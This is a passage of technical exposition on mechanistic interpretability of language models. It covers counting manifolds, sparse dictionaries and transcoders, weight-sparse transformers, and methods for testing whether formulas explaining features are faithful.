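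Pair scores become hard to interpret when many features represent different values of the same quantity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict where each line ends, although it receives tokens, not characters. In one prompt, lines can have up to 50 characters, and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit, so the model predicts a line break.

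An attribution graph for this prompt contained features for the position in the line, the width of the previous line and the number of characters remaining. The researchers found ten position features with overlapping ranges, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters. As the character count rises, their combined contribution to the residual stream moves along a curve. A six-dimensional subspace contains 95% of the variance among the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150.

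This curve explains how a head can compare two counts. As a simplified example, suppose the model represents the current count i and the line width k as points on a circle, at angles ωi and ωk. The QK circuit can rotate one of them by a further angle ωε before taking the dot product, which gives a score of

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

The score is highest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model represented both counts along a straight line, the QK circuit could only multiply them, so the score would not peak at a particular difference between them.

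The researchers found several heads that work in roughly this way. In the residual stream, vectors for the count and the line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one such head applies its query and key weights, the similarity is close to 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count. The head then attends to the previous line break and activates features for the approaching end of the line.

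One head isn't enough, because its output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The model uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, whose outputs add up to a curve that distinguishes all the values. Several heads together thus compute the feature for a certain number of remaining characters. We could also describe each head with a table of scores for pairs of count and width features, but one rotation and one offset per head are much easier to understand. Gurnee and colleagues call the added complexity of the feature description a "complexity tax".

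The current count also comes from several heads. In the first layer, each head attends only to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, m, and then spreads its attention over up to r recent tokens. Since a token has about four characters on average, the head's output means roughly

- 4m characters while it attends only to the line break
- 4(m + r) characters once it no longer attends to the line break at all

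plus a correction if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. With invented values of m = 4 and r = 8, these estimates are 16 and 48 characters. Heads with different values of m and r cover different parts of the line, and heads in the second layer refine the estimate.

The summed outputs of five first-layer heads predict the true count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, these values would correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 7.5 characters. Because the figures use the heads' actual outputs, they show that the heads together contain a good estimate of the count, but not that the rule with m and r reproduces what each head does.

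Interventions support the overall account. When the researchers replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for another count, within the six-dimensional subspace, the prediction of a line break changed accordingly. They also used the attention patterns to find inputs that disrupt the model's predictions. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks positions in lists of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium prompt drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. They tried 180 two-character strings, most of which had only a moderate effect. Strings that drew away more attention also tended to lower the probability of a line break more. These strings act like the distractors in absence rules.

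This is close to a formula because we know which quantities enter the computation and how the heads combine them. To complete the formula, we would have to write each of the ten position features as a function of the preceding tokens' lengths, with coefficients, and compare the result with the feature's activation. The account also leaves out the MLPs, because the attention heads affect the count representation four times as much. It doesn't explain how the model derives one line width from several earlier lines of different lengths either. The model might use their maximum or a weighted average.

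The researchers could describe the geometry only because they knew what quantity they were looking for and could vary it in synthetic text. Even so, they first trained probes for the wrong quantities and made little progress until they used the features to identify the right ones. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on models with public weights, also found SAE features that peak at certain positions in the line, but the features' automatically generated labels often didn't mention counting.

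## Training dictionaries and models for fewer connections

Most of the methods so far start from a trained model and dictionary and look for a short formula. If a target depends on hundreds of upstream features, as the count of 512 in the two-layer model seemed to suggest, there may be no short formula to find. Several groups therefore change the training so that features have fewer connections. Some change only the dictionary, others replace it with a decomposition of the weights, and one group trains new language models in which almost all weights are zero.

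### Penalising the Jacobian

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two SAEs together, one on an MLP's input x and one on its output y. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

where k is the number of features that each SAE keeps active, and Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of output feature i with respect to input feature j. For features that are active, this derivative is the coefficient that linearisation gives, vᵢ·dⱼ. The third term therefore rewards pairs of dictionaries in which most of these coefficients are close to zero.

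For Pythia-410M, which has 65,536 features on each side, the matrix J has about 4.3 billion entries. But only 32 features are active in each SAE on any one token, so at most 1,024 entries matter. The researchers derived a formula for computing these entries with three matrix multiplications. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of SAEs with the penalty took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two.

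A larger λ gives fewer large derivatives but worse reconstruction. On Pythia-410M, Farnik's team found a good compromise at λ = 0.5, where the dictionaries preserved the model's predictions only slightly less well than ordinary SAEs and had far fewer large derivatives. The features scored about as well as ordinary ones on automatic tests of interpretability. When λ was too high, almost all the damage occurred in the output SAE, and the researchers don't know why. An output feature with many inputs may incur a large penalty, so that training replaces it with something simpler. In that case, the method would avoid some complicated output features instead of explaining them.

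A derivative describes only small changes, so the team also tested a large change. They subtracted 1 from an input feature's activation (the median activation was 2.5) and compared the resulting change in an output feature with the derivative. The two were nearly equal in size for 97.7% of 10 million pairs, and they conclude that the MLP is mostly linear between the two dictionaries.

This is weaker evidence of linearity than it sounds, because the test changes only one input at a time. The product ab would pass, even though it is not a linear function of a and b. Subtracting 1 from a lowers the product by exactly b, which is also the derivative with respect to a. The test also uses only pairs of features that were already active, so it provides little information about what switches a target feature on.

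A sparse Jacobian on each token doesn't guarantee a short list of inputs overall. A target feature could depend on only three upstream features at a time, but on a different three in each of a thousand contexts. Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse Jacobian doesn't by itself imply sparse connections. Their method also handles only one MLP at a time, and it doesn't handle the gated MLPs that most recent models use.

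### A fixed set of connections

A stricter approach makes the connections the same for every input. In a sparsely connected cross-layer transcoder, each feature's activation is

σ( Σᵢ mᵢVᵢfᵢ + b )

where Vᵢ is the virtual weight from upstream feature i, and mᵢ is either 0 or 1. Training learns the values of mᵢ along with the dictionaries and penalises the number of ones. If a target keeps ten connections, this formula has ten terms and no others, apart from the bias and a direct contribution from the token embedding. It comes close to the definition of a closed-form explanation given earlier, except that the attention weights and normalisation scales still come from the original model.

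The drawback is the same as in the toy case. If training drops the weak upstream features that interfere with the AND neuron, the formula stays short but is wrong when several of those features are on together with negation.

In a preliminary experiment on Pythia-70M, reconstruction quality improved as the number of connections rose, but it levelled off well below that of ordinary dictionaries. Each feature's formula uses the results of earlier features' formulas and leaves out the error terms, so errors accumulate from layer to layer even when every connection is kept. Training also left many features permanently inactive. With a median of about 100 connections per feature, the features and their strongest connections often made sense, but the researcher doubted that they revealed more than the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries would. He expected a clear benefit only below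 about 20 connections.

Feature splitting may keep the number of connections from getting this low. If the upstream dictionary has no general animal feature, a target feature that responds to animals needs separate connections for elephants, lizards, cats and other animals, as with the four negation features in the toy case.

### Predicting the next layer's features

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train each layer's features to predict the next layer's features, without penalising connections. Their transcoders take the residual stream before a layer and predict the stream after it, so they replace attention as well as the MLP. Their input is only the current token's vector, so they can reproduce what attention adds only where it is predictable from that vector.

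Training has two phases. In the first, each transcoder keeps 64 features active and learns to predict the next residual stream vector, ĥ. In the second, it keeps 32, and the researchers work backwards from the last layer. They pass ĥ through the next layer's encoder and minimise

‖ẑ − z‖²

where ẑ contains the feature activations computed from ĥ, and z those computed from the model's real vector. The last layer learns to match the model's output probabilities instead.

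Kaneko and colleagues measure how concentrated the connections are by taking the virtual weights from one feature to all features in the next layer and calculating what share of their total size belongs to the five largest. In GPT-2 Large, this share averaged 54.5% for the new method, compared with 29.5% for ordinary transcoders and 23.1% for SAEs. The new method was only slightly less accurate, leaving 14.2% of the variance in the next vector unexplained, compared with 13.7% for a control trained on the same schedule but without the sparse target in the second phase.

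These shares are puzzlingly large. Two random directions in GPT-2 Large's 1,280 dimensions have an average overlap of about 0.02. With 20,480 features in the next layer, these overlaps would total more than 450, and even five perfect matches would be only about 1% of that. Either the dictionaries overlap much less than we would expect from superposition, or many encoder vectors are very short. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the values.

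The measure also counts how many later features one upstream feature influences, but to explain a target, we need to know how many upstream features influence it. Even if every upstream feature had only five strong outgoing connections, a thousand upstream features could still connect strongly to the same target.

Another concern is that the features that best predict the next layer may hardly change between layers. One language model described pairs of strongly connected features, and another judged whether the descriptions shared a concept. They did in 72% of the pairs, compared with 48% for an alternative kind of SAE. The researchers consider this preliminary evidence of consistent meaning. But when two connected features have the same meaning, the later one is more likely to be carried over from the earlier layer than newly computed. The method may therefore be better at tracing features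 back to the layer where they arise than at explaining how they are computed there.

Kaneko and colleagues warn that their concentration measure overlaps with their training objective and doesn't establish interpretability. In one control, they trained a matrix to map one layer's features directly to the next layer's, bypassing the residual stream. The five largest connections then had an average share of 76.6% across eight models, compared with 53.7% for the main method. But the pre-activations of neighbouring layers were no easier to predict from one another than if the residual stream hadn't changed. So a training objective can produce concentrated connections that reveal very little about the model.

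### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights instead of its activations. In its latest version, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ꜀ w꜀r꜀ᵀ

Given an input x, subcomponent c computes the dot product r꜀·x and outputs the vector w꜀ scaled by the result. The vectors r꜀ and w꜀ therefore correspond to a feature's encoder and decoder vectors. Subcomponents have no threshold function, so one counts as active on an input if it is necessary for the model's output on that input. Each layer also has an extra matrix, equal to the original weights minus the sum of the layer's subcomponents, so that adding everything together gives exactly the original weights.

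Training looks for subcomponents such that the model needs as few as possible on any one input, and such that removing any combination of the others leaves the output unchanged. The second condition covers every combination because subcomponents can cancel each other. If two of them add +5 and −5 to the same neuron, a test that only removed both together would classify both as unnecessary, although removing either one alone changes the neuron's input by 5. An earlier version of the method removed random combinations of subcomponents, while the new one searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most.

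The same matrix can be split in many ways, much like the eigenvectors of an interaction matrix. A matrix that copies a and b unchanged can be split into one subcomponent for a and one for b, or into one for a + b and one for a − b. When only a is on, the first split needs one subcomponent and the second needs both. Training for few subcomponents per input therefore favours the first split, as long as a and b often occur separately. It can also favour a less readable split. The AND neuron ReLU(2a + 2b − 3) does nothing unless a and b are both on, so if nothing else in the model uses them, a single subcomponent that reads a + b can replace separate ones for a and b.

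Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, also consider such decompositions non-unique without further constraints. They tie each weight component to the activation features it reads or writes, and demonstrate this on Qwen-3-8B. This again requires a feature dictionary, which depends on how it was trained, but it makes the components easier to relate to a target feature.

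Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They report that it gives a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders, with similar interpretability and less feature splitting. The method also works on attention, where subcomponents typically span several heads. One pair of subcomponents, in the query and key weights, detects "it" together with forms of "to be", much like the "it is" feature from the linearisation experiments. They also edited some subcomponents by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

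The main advantage of parameter decomposition for explaining a feature is that the parts belong to the original network, so we don't rely on an imitation of the MLP that could be wrong. It also reduces the number of weights we have to consider on a given input. But the MLP's nonlinear function still sits between the subcomponents that feed into its neurons and those that use the neurons' outputs, and the decomposition doesn't turn the remaining weights into a short formula.

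### Language models with mostly zero weights

The most drastic option is to train a new language model with few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. These models need no separate dictionary, because they use neurons and single coordinates of the residual stream as the features.

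They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform the task with all other nodes frozen at their average activation. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss.

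The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP is positive for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses fewer than a quarter of them.

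A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A head spreads its attention evenly over the text and averages a signal that is on at every opening bracket. The result is roughly

depth = number of opening brackets / number of tokens

and a later head checks whether it exceeds a threshold. This formula predicts specific mistakes. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would distinguish them. But in 40 tokens, two brackets give only 0.05, and the model should treat the nested list as a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that it does fail on long nested lists, and that an unmatched bracket in a comment can make it close a flat list with two brackets. This is strong evidence for the formula, since it correctly predicted errors on inputs outside the original task.

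These are favourable cases, though, because the team chose the three circuits for their apparent simplicity. They spent about a day on each. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that they could have traced the circuit without examples of the task.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing a task. They remove one weight at a time and ask a language model to write a short rule describing where the predictions change. Then they restore the weight only where the rule applies and check on new text whether this repairs most of the damage. Rules passed this test for 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in one of Gao's models and 9.6% in a second sparse model. They passed for 1.5% in an ordinary model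 with the same architecture as that second model, and for 0.4% in Pythia-70M.

The comparison somewhat favours sparse models, because each weight in an ordinary model has a smaller effect, which is harder to measure. Even in the sparse models, the method found no adequate rule for most nonzero weights, although the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and not to meaning. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. Still, for one neuron that fires on numbers, the description is about as short as we could hope for. The neuron has only nine nonzero input weights, and the method found a rule for each, such as one for two-digit numbers.

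Gao and colleagues estimate that these sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar capability, and don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes a model easier to interpret but worse at prediction. Increasing the model's size improves both, but the team struggled to keep circuits interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

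To study ordinary models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test on colons at the end of a line had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models represent the same information, but they don't show that the ordinary model computes it in the same way.

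### Does the sparsity belong to the model?

Researchers disagree about what such results show. One view is that trained networks already have sparse structure, which superposition and ordinary dictionaries obscure. Gao and colleagues cite the hypothesis that an ordinary model approximates a much larger sparse network. The opposing view is that a training penalty will produce sparse connections whether or not the original model has them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim raise this possibility for parameter decomposition and give it as one reason to study raw weights.

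In support of the first view, Farnik's team compared trained models with copies whose weights they had reset to random values. The Jacobians were much sparser in the trained models, where the penalty also made a bigger relative difference. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, gives evidence that doesn't involve a sparsity penalty. They find that the MLP neurons of ordinary models are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as SAE features. The trick with long nested lists also worked on ordinary models about as capable as Gao's, so the ordinary models may count brackets in a similar way.

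The evidence for the second view concerns particular explanations. The Jacobian penalty raised the share of linear connections between features, so some of the simplicity came from the choice of dictionary. The direct mapping in the sparse-to-sparse experiment had the most concentrated connections but almost no explanatory value.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiments on English stories and also found smaller circuits in sparse models, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on a third. But the search also found a small circuit for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing correctly between "he" and "she".

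Some nodes also changed meaning when the rest of the network was absent. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit. In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun for the first of two people, and the search for circuits used only examples with one man and one woman. On new examples with two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, while many circuits were almost always wrong. These circuits had apparently learned to pick the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's.

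Drori blames the search for small circuits and says his results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. He also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao's team set them to their average values, and he thinks averages might have given more faithful but much larger circuits. In a reply to his post, one of the researchers behind parameter decomposition reports similar problems and attributes them to removed nodes that cancel each other, as in the example with +5 and −5. The researcher proposes the same remedy, which is to remove random or deliberately harmful combinations of nodes.

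The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because a trained model can have sparse structure even when a particular short formula, found under pressure to be short, describes something else. For dictionaries and transcoders, we can test this by checking whether the connections that the formula leaves out have no effect in the original model. In a weight-sparse model, the missing connections don't exist. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* presents this as the approach's big advantage, since it rules out interference weights. A formula that includes every nonzero weight on the paths to a target is therefore exact for that model. Applying it to an ordinary model requires separate evidence, which so far consists mainly of the two bridge experiments and the shared mistake with brackets.

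## Testing an explanation of a feature

A formula that leaves out some of the weights behind its target feature may be wrong, so we need to test it. The easiest test is to compare its output with the target's actual activation on text that we didn't use to find the formula. We can then change an upstream feature inside the model, write inputs that the formula predicts will activate the target, and run the model with the formula in place of the target. Each test takes more work than the one before but can reveal mistakes that the earlier ones miss.

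### Predicting activations on unseen text

Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 tokens. An explanation predicts that it is active on 120 tokens, and 80 of these predictions are right.

| | Feature on | Feature off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted on | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Predicted off | 20 | 9,860 | 9,880 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The explanation is right on 9,940 tokens, an accuracy of 99.4%. But always answering "off" would score 99.0%. The following scores are more informative because they ignore the 9,860 easy cases:

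- Precision, the share of predicted activations that are real, is 80/120 = 0.67.
- Recall, the share of real activations that the explanation predicts, is 80/100 = 0.80.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.73. For "always off" it is 0.

Precision also has to be measured on ordinary text. On a sample with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, like the one used to test the attention rules, it would be 0.995 here.

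A formula also predicts how active the feature is, and researchers often measure the accuracy of these predictions by correlation. Some calculate it only on tokens where the feature is active, as Pearce's team did for their low-rank formulas, which leaves out false activations on other tokens. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 tokens, with an activation of 1 on half of them and 3 on the other half. A formula that reproduces these values exactly has a correlation of 1 on active tokens. But if it also outputs 1 or 3, equally often, on 900 of the other tokens and 0 on the rest, then 90% of its predicted activations are false, and its correlation over all tokens is only 0.30. Its mean squared error is 0.45, nine times the error of always predicting zero.

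Correlation on active tokens can also understate how good a formula is. A formula that outputs 2 whenever this feature is on, and 0 otherwise, has no false positives or false negatives, and its squared error is a fifth of that from always predicting zero. But it explains none of the variation among active tokens, because its output there is constant. It therefore seems best to report F1 together with the squared error over all tokens, relative to always predicting zero.

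Testing an explanation of a rare feature takes a lot of text. A recall of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.04 when it is estimated from 100 tokens where the feature is active. If the feature is active on one token in 100,000, finding 100 such tokens would take about 10 million tokens of text.

### Changing an upstream feature

A formula can predict a target feature's activations well even if its inputs don't affect the target, because both may share a cause. To rule this out, we change an upstream feature in the original model and compare the target's response with the prediction. If the formula is ReLU(2a + 2b − 3) and both inputs are 1, setting a to 0 should switch the target off, and raising b to 1.5 instead should increase its activation from 1 to 2.

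*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance. For a formula, this means saying beforehand which interventions it should predict the effects of and how much error we would accept. The definition also requires that the model's training covered such interventions. Ordinary language models don't meet this condition, so a prediction may fail partly because the intervention put the model in a state it doesn't normally enter.

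A gradient can give a very poor estimate of the effect of a large change, as it did for the `'t` feature, but the dictionary's selection rule can also cause errors. Suppose the target feature in a TopK SAE has a pre-activation of 5.0, and the cutoff for the top k features is 4.8. An upstream feature contributes 0.3 to the target's pre-activation. If we remove it, the pre-activation falls to 4.7, below the cutoff, so the target's activation drops from 5.0 to 0. A formula that ignores the cutoff would predict a drop of only 0.3.

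Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much competition between features for the top k places affects predictions. Li set one feature at a time to zero and used gradients to predict the change in all features of the next layer's SAE. An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and predicting no change gives an error of 1. On one pair of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the median error was 0.739 when the prediction kept the original selection of active features. It fell to 0.121 when Li added the predicted changes to all pre-activations and selected the top k again. Features in ReLU SAEs don't compete in this way, and for a pair of them on a closely related model, the median error was 0.075 without this correction.

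For a TopK target, we need both a good formula for the pre-activation and the cutoff, which depends on the other features. The correction stops helping when the changes are large. When Li removed all 16 active features at once on the same TopK pair, the correction did slightly worse than keeping the original selection (0.670 against 0.631).

### Building inputs from the formula

Ordinary text may contain few of the combinations of upstream features on which a formula and the target feature disagree, so we should write texts that contain them. For an AND of negation and negative sentiment, we need texts with neither, with each one alone, and with both, and the target should fire only on texts with both. We also have to check that the upstream features respond to our texts as intended, because otherwise the texts may be why a test fails, rather than the formula.

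Some explanations in earlier sections passed a test like this. De-embedding correctly predicted that an unrelated Hindi character would activate a feature for code, and the formula for bracket depth predicted mistakes on long nested lists. Results were more mixed for two features in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect lists of present-tense verbs such as "edit, build, install". The researchers had a language model write 20 prompts with such lists and 20 without. The features fired at the expected places in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. The description seems specific enough, but it omits some condition that the other nine lists didn't meet. We should be able to identify that condition from a formula for the features.

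We can also look for inputs on which the formula is likely to fail. In the toy case with interference, these would be texts that contain negation and several of the weak upstream features the short formula leaves out, but no negative sentiment.

### Putting the formula into the model

Finally, we can replace the feature's activation with the formula's output, let the model continue, and see how much worse its predictions become. The increase in loss means little by itself, because most features matter on very few tokens. Suppose the loss is 3.0000 with the real feature, 3.0010 with the feature set to zero, and 3.0002 with the formula. An increase of 0.0002 looks negligible, but even deleting the feature costs only 0.0010. A better score is the share of the damage that the formula prevents:

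(loss with feature at zero − loss with formula) / (loss with feature at zero − loss with real feature)

Here it is 0.8. A formula that is no better than deleting the feature scores 0.

Scores of this form become unstable when the denominator is close to zero. One project used a similar score for a circuit of about 1,000 nodes that chooses verb forms in Gemma 2 2B. The average over all prompts was 0.83, but it fell to 0.53 when the researchers kept only the prompts where the full model was confident. On those prompts, the circuit worked well about half the time and failed almost completely otherwise. An average can hide this split, so we should look at individual prompts too.

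In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI tried the same kind of replacement with sentences instead of formulas. They trained a transcoder on the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features, 32 of which are active on each token. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature from texts that activated it. Another model, Llama 3 8B, read each explanation with a new text and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the feature should be active on the last token. These ratings replaced the output of the transcoder's encoder, while the decoder stayed the same. Testing 10,000 texts required about 327 million ratings.

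The raw ratings were far too high, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled them to match the distribution of each feature's real activations. For a feature that is on for one token in 1,000, only the highest 0.1% of its ratings would stay above zero. Even with the rescaled ratings, the model performed about as badly as when they set the MLP's output to zero. Its loss matched that of a version of Pythia trained on only 10–15% of the data. The transcoder itself caused part of this increase, since inserting it without any sentences raised the loss to that of a version trained on 25% of the data. Replacing a random selection of features with sentences harmed the model more than deleting the same share of the transcoder.

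The rewritten model did beat zeroing when the researchers rescaled the ratings to the empirical distribution. They expect more calibration data would have the same effect, but checking this was too expensive.

The main problem was false positives. The explanations were right on around 80% of the tokens where their features are off, which implies that about 6,500 features would be wrongly marked as active at each token. Even at 99%, there would be about 320 such errors per token, ten times the number of features that should be active. The explanation in the table above reaches 99.6%, but if all 32,768 explanations were as good, they would still mark about 132 wrong features as active at each token and only 26 of the right ones.

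A sentence such as "words related to law" doesn't specify how closely related a word has to be, whereas a formula has a bias that sets the threshold. A formula also doesn't need another language model to interpret it. The transcoder's encoder is itself a formula, and by definition it gives every activation correctly. So the experiment shows only that these sentences, as Llama applied them, were too imprecise, not that rewriting a layer is impossible.

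Shortening a formula can bring the problem back, because omitting a term may push an inactive feature over its threshold. With 32 of 32,768 features active, correct activations outnumber false ones only if a set of formulas wrongly activates fewer than about one in 1,000 inactive features. Mistakes don't accumulate this way with a formula for a single feature, so passing the test for one feature is much easier than rewriting a layer.

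### What the error term contains

A formula written in terms of upstream features also leaves out the SAE's error, the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this error is surprisingly predictable from the original activation. In Gemma 2 and Llama models, linear predictions explained 15–72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and typically 70–95% of the variance in its squared length.

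Missing features are one reason a linear map can predict part of the error. Suppose the dictionary has no feature for a unit vector d that is orthogonal to all its feature directions. The error then includes (d·x)d, which is a linear function of the activation x. A wider dictionary might learn d and remove this part of the error.

The part that no linear map can predict seems harder to remove. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the number of features grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted curve gives the following shares of the activation's variance:

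| Features in the SAE | Unexplained by the SAE | Unexplained even with the linear map |
|---|---|---|
| About 16,000 | 31% | 12% |
| About 1 million | 22% | 12% |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 19% | 12% |

Both parts of the error affected the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part reconstructed its input less well than the SAE for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable on an automatic test. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that an SAE has not yet learned.

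Predicting the error from x doesn't explain it, because x includes everything the dictionary missed. A prediction from the features of earlier components would be closer to an explanation, but it accounted for at most about 10% of the total error in the layer tested.

The error term also changes when we intervene on features. Li inserted his predicted activations into Pythia-70M, kept the error term at its old value, and measured how well they predicted the change in the model's preference between two verb forms. Correcting the selection had made his feature predictions much more accurate, but it made the output predictions worse. Their average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 without the correction and 0.237 for predicting no change. In the real model, the error term shifts when features enter or leave the selection and cancels much of their effect. A formula can therefore predict feature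 activations accurately and still fail a test that holds the error term fixed.

The project on verb forms in Gemma 2 2B gives some idea of how the error affects a circuit. The model had to choose the verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". When the researchers replaced the residual stream's error terms at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers, the circuit's score fell to 0.13. When they also restored the 25 most important SAE features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values, the score rose to roughly 0.75–0.9. Restoring only a few features per layer across layers 16 to 21 removed the damage completely.

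So on this task, the error terms seem to matter mainly because later layers use them to compute ordinary features. They may contain partly computed versions of these features, which the model builds up over several layers, or complete features that the earlier SAEs missed. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. Either way, a formula that computes one of the later features from earlier SAE features alone would leave out some of that feature's most important inputs.

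### Right outputs from a different mechanism

Even an error-free replacement could mislead us, because different mechanisms can give the same outputs. Some replacements match the original closely. When Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 MLPs in their image generator with transcoders, the images kept their composition and lost mainly fine details. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same most likely next token as the original 98.7% of the time. The paper concludes that the quality of the replacement can't explain why a certain kind of circuit was missing from that model. That conclusion seems too strong because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, comparing outputs treats two mechanisms as equally faithful if they always give the same output in tests.

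Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates the problem with a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned this mechanism. Olah then repeated one input, p, in the training data. This input is 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises p and outputs p, although the original network treats p like any other input. Memorising p is useful because it lets the transcoder use one active feature instead of three.

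As an invented example, suppose the memorised feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes its value to each of the first three outputs, while the ordinary features stay off. For the input (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If we lower x₂ to 0.5, the original network gives (1, 0.5, 1), but the replacement gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). An attribution based on the replacement would also show all three inputs contributing to the first output, when only x₁ does. We would miss these errors if we tested only the repeated input, but we can find them by changing one input at a time.

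In Olah's experiments, memorisation increased with both the frequency of the repeated input and the pressure for sparsity. His proposed remedy is to penalise the difference between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP during training:

‖J_MLP − J_T‖²

Computing both matrices in full would take a great deal of computation, so he compares their effects on random vectors instead. The penalty removed the memorised feature, but the ordinary features remained slightly distorted.

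Olah calls the note very preliminary and points out two limits. A transcoder can match the MLP's Jacobian artificially by adding features with large weights and very negative biases, which affect the gradient while barely being active. A perfect match may also be undesirable because of superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, its activation opens small paths for those features too. These paths appear in the MLP's Jacobian, but a good explanation should leave them out.

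A transcoder can get the outputs right without finding the right directions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests this in a model whose true output directions are known. The transcoder's normalised output error was only 0.01, but its decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 to the true directions. An SAE did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465.

Cross-layer transcoders have an additional way to go wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that they can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps. The toy model computes

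(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. Its first layer computes the two XORs and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without ever using a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features formed a look-up table, including one feature for each of the four inputs that make the whole expression true. Separate transcoders for each layer did find the second step.

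The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because letting an active feature write to more layers adds little to the penalty. The penalty typically depends on the length of all the feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. For four vectors of length 1, that length is √4 = 2, whereas four separate features with one such vector each would add 4. The researchers suggest adding up the individual vectors' lengths instead, or limiting how many layers a feature can write to. They hadn't tested either remedy. In an informal trial of the first one on a Qwen 3 model, the number of active features per layer hardly changed.

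The same disagreement may occur in real language models. The two features for lists of present-tense verbs in Gemma 2 2B came from separate transcoders, and they help predict "sell" in a well-known software licence. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no matching features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph suggested that the model had memorised the text. The correct explanation is not known, but the effect on the invented licence favours the one from the separate transcoders.

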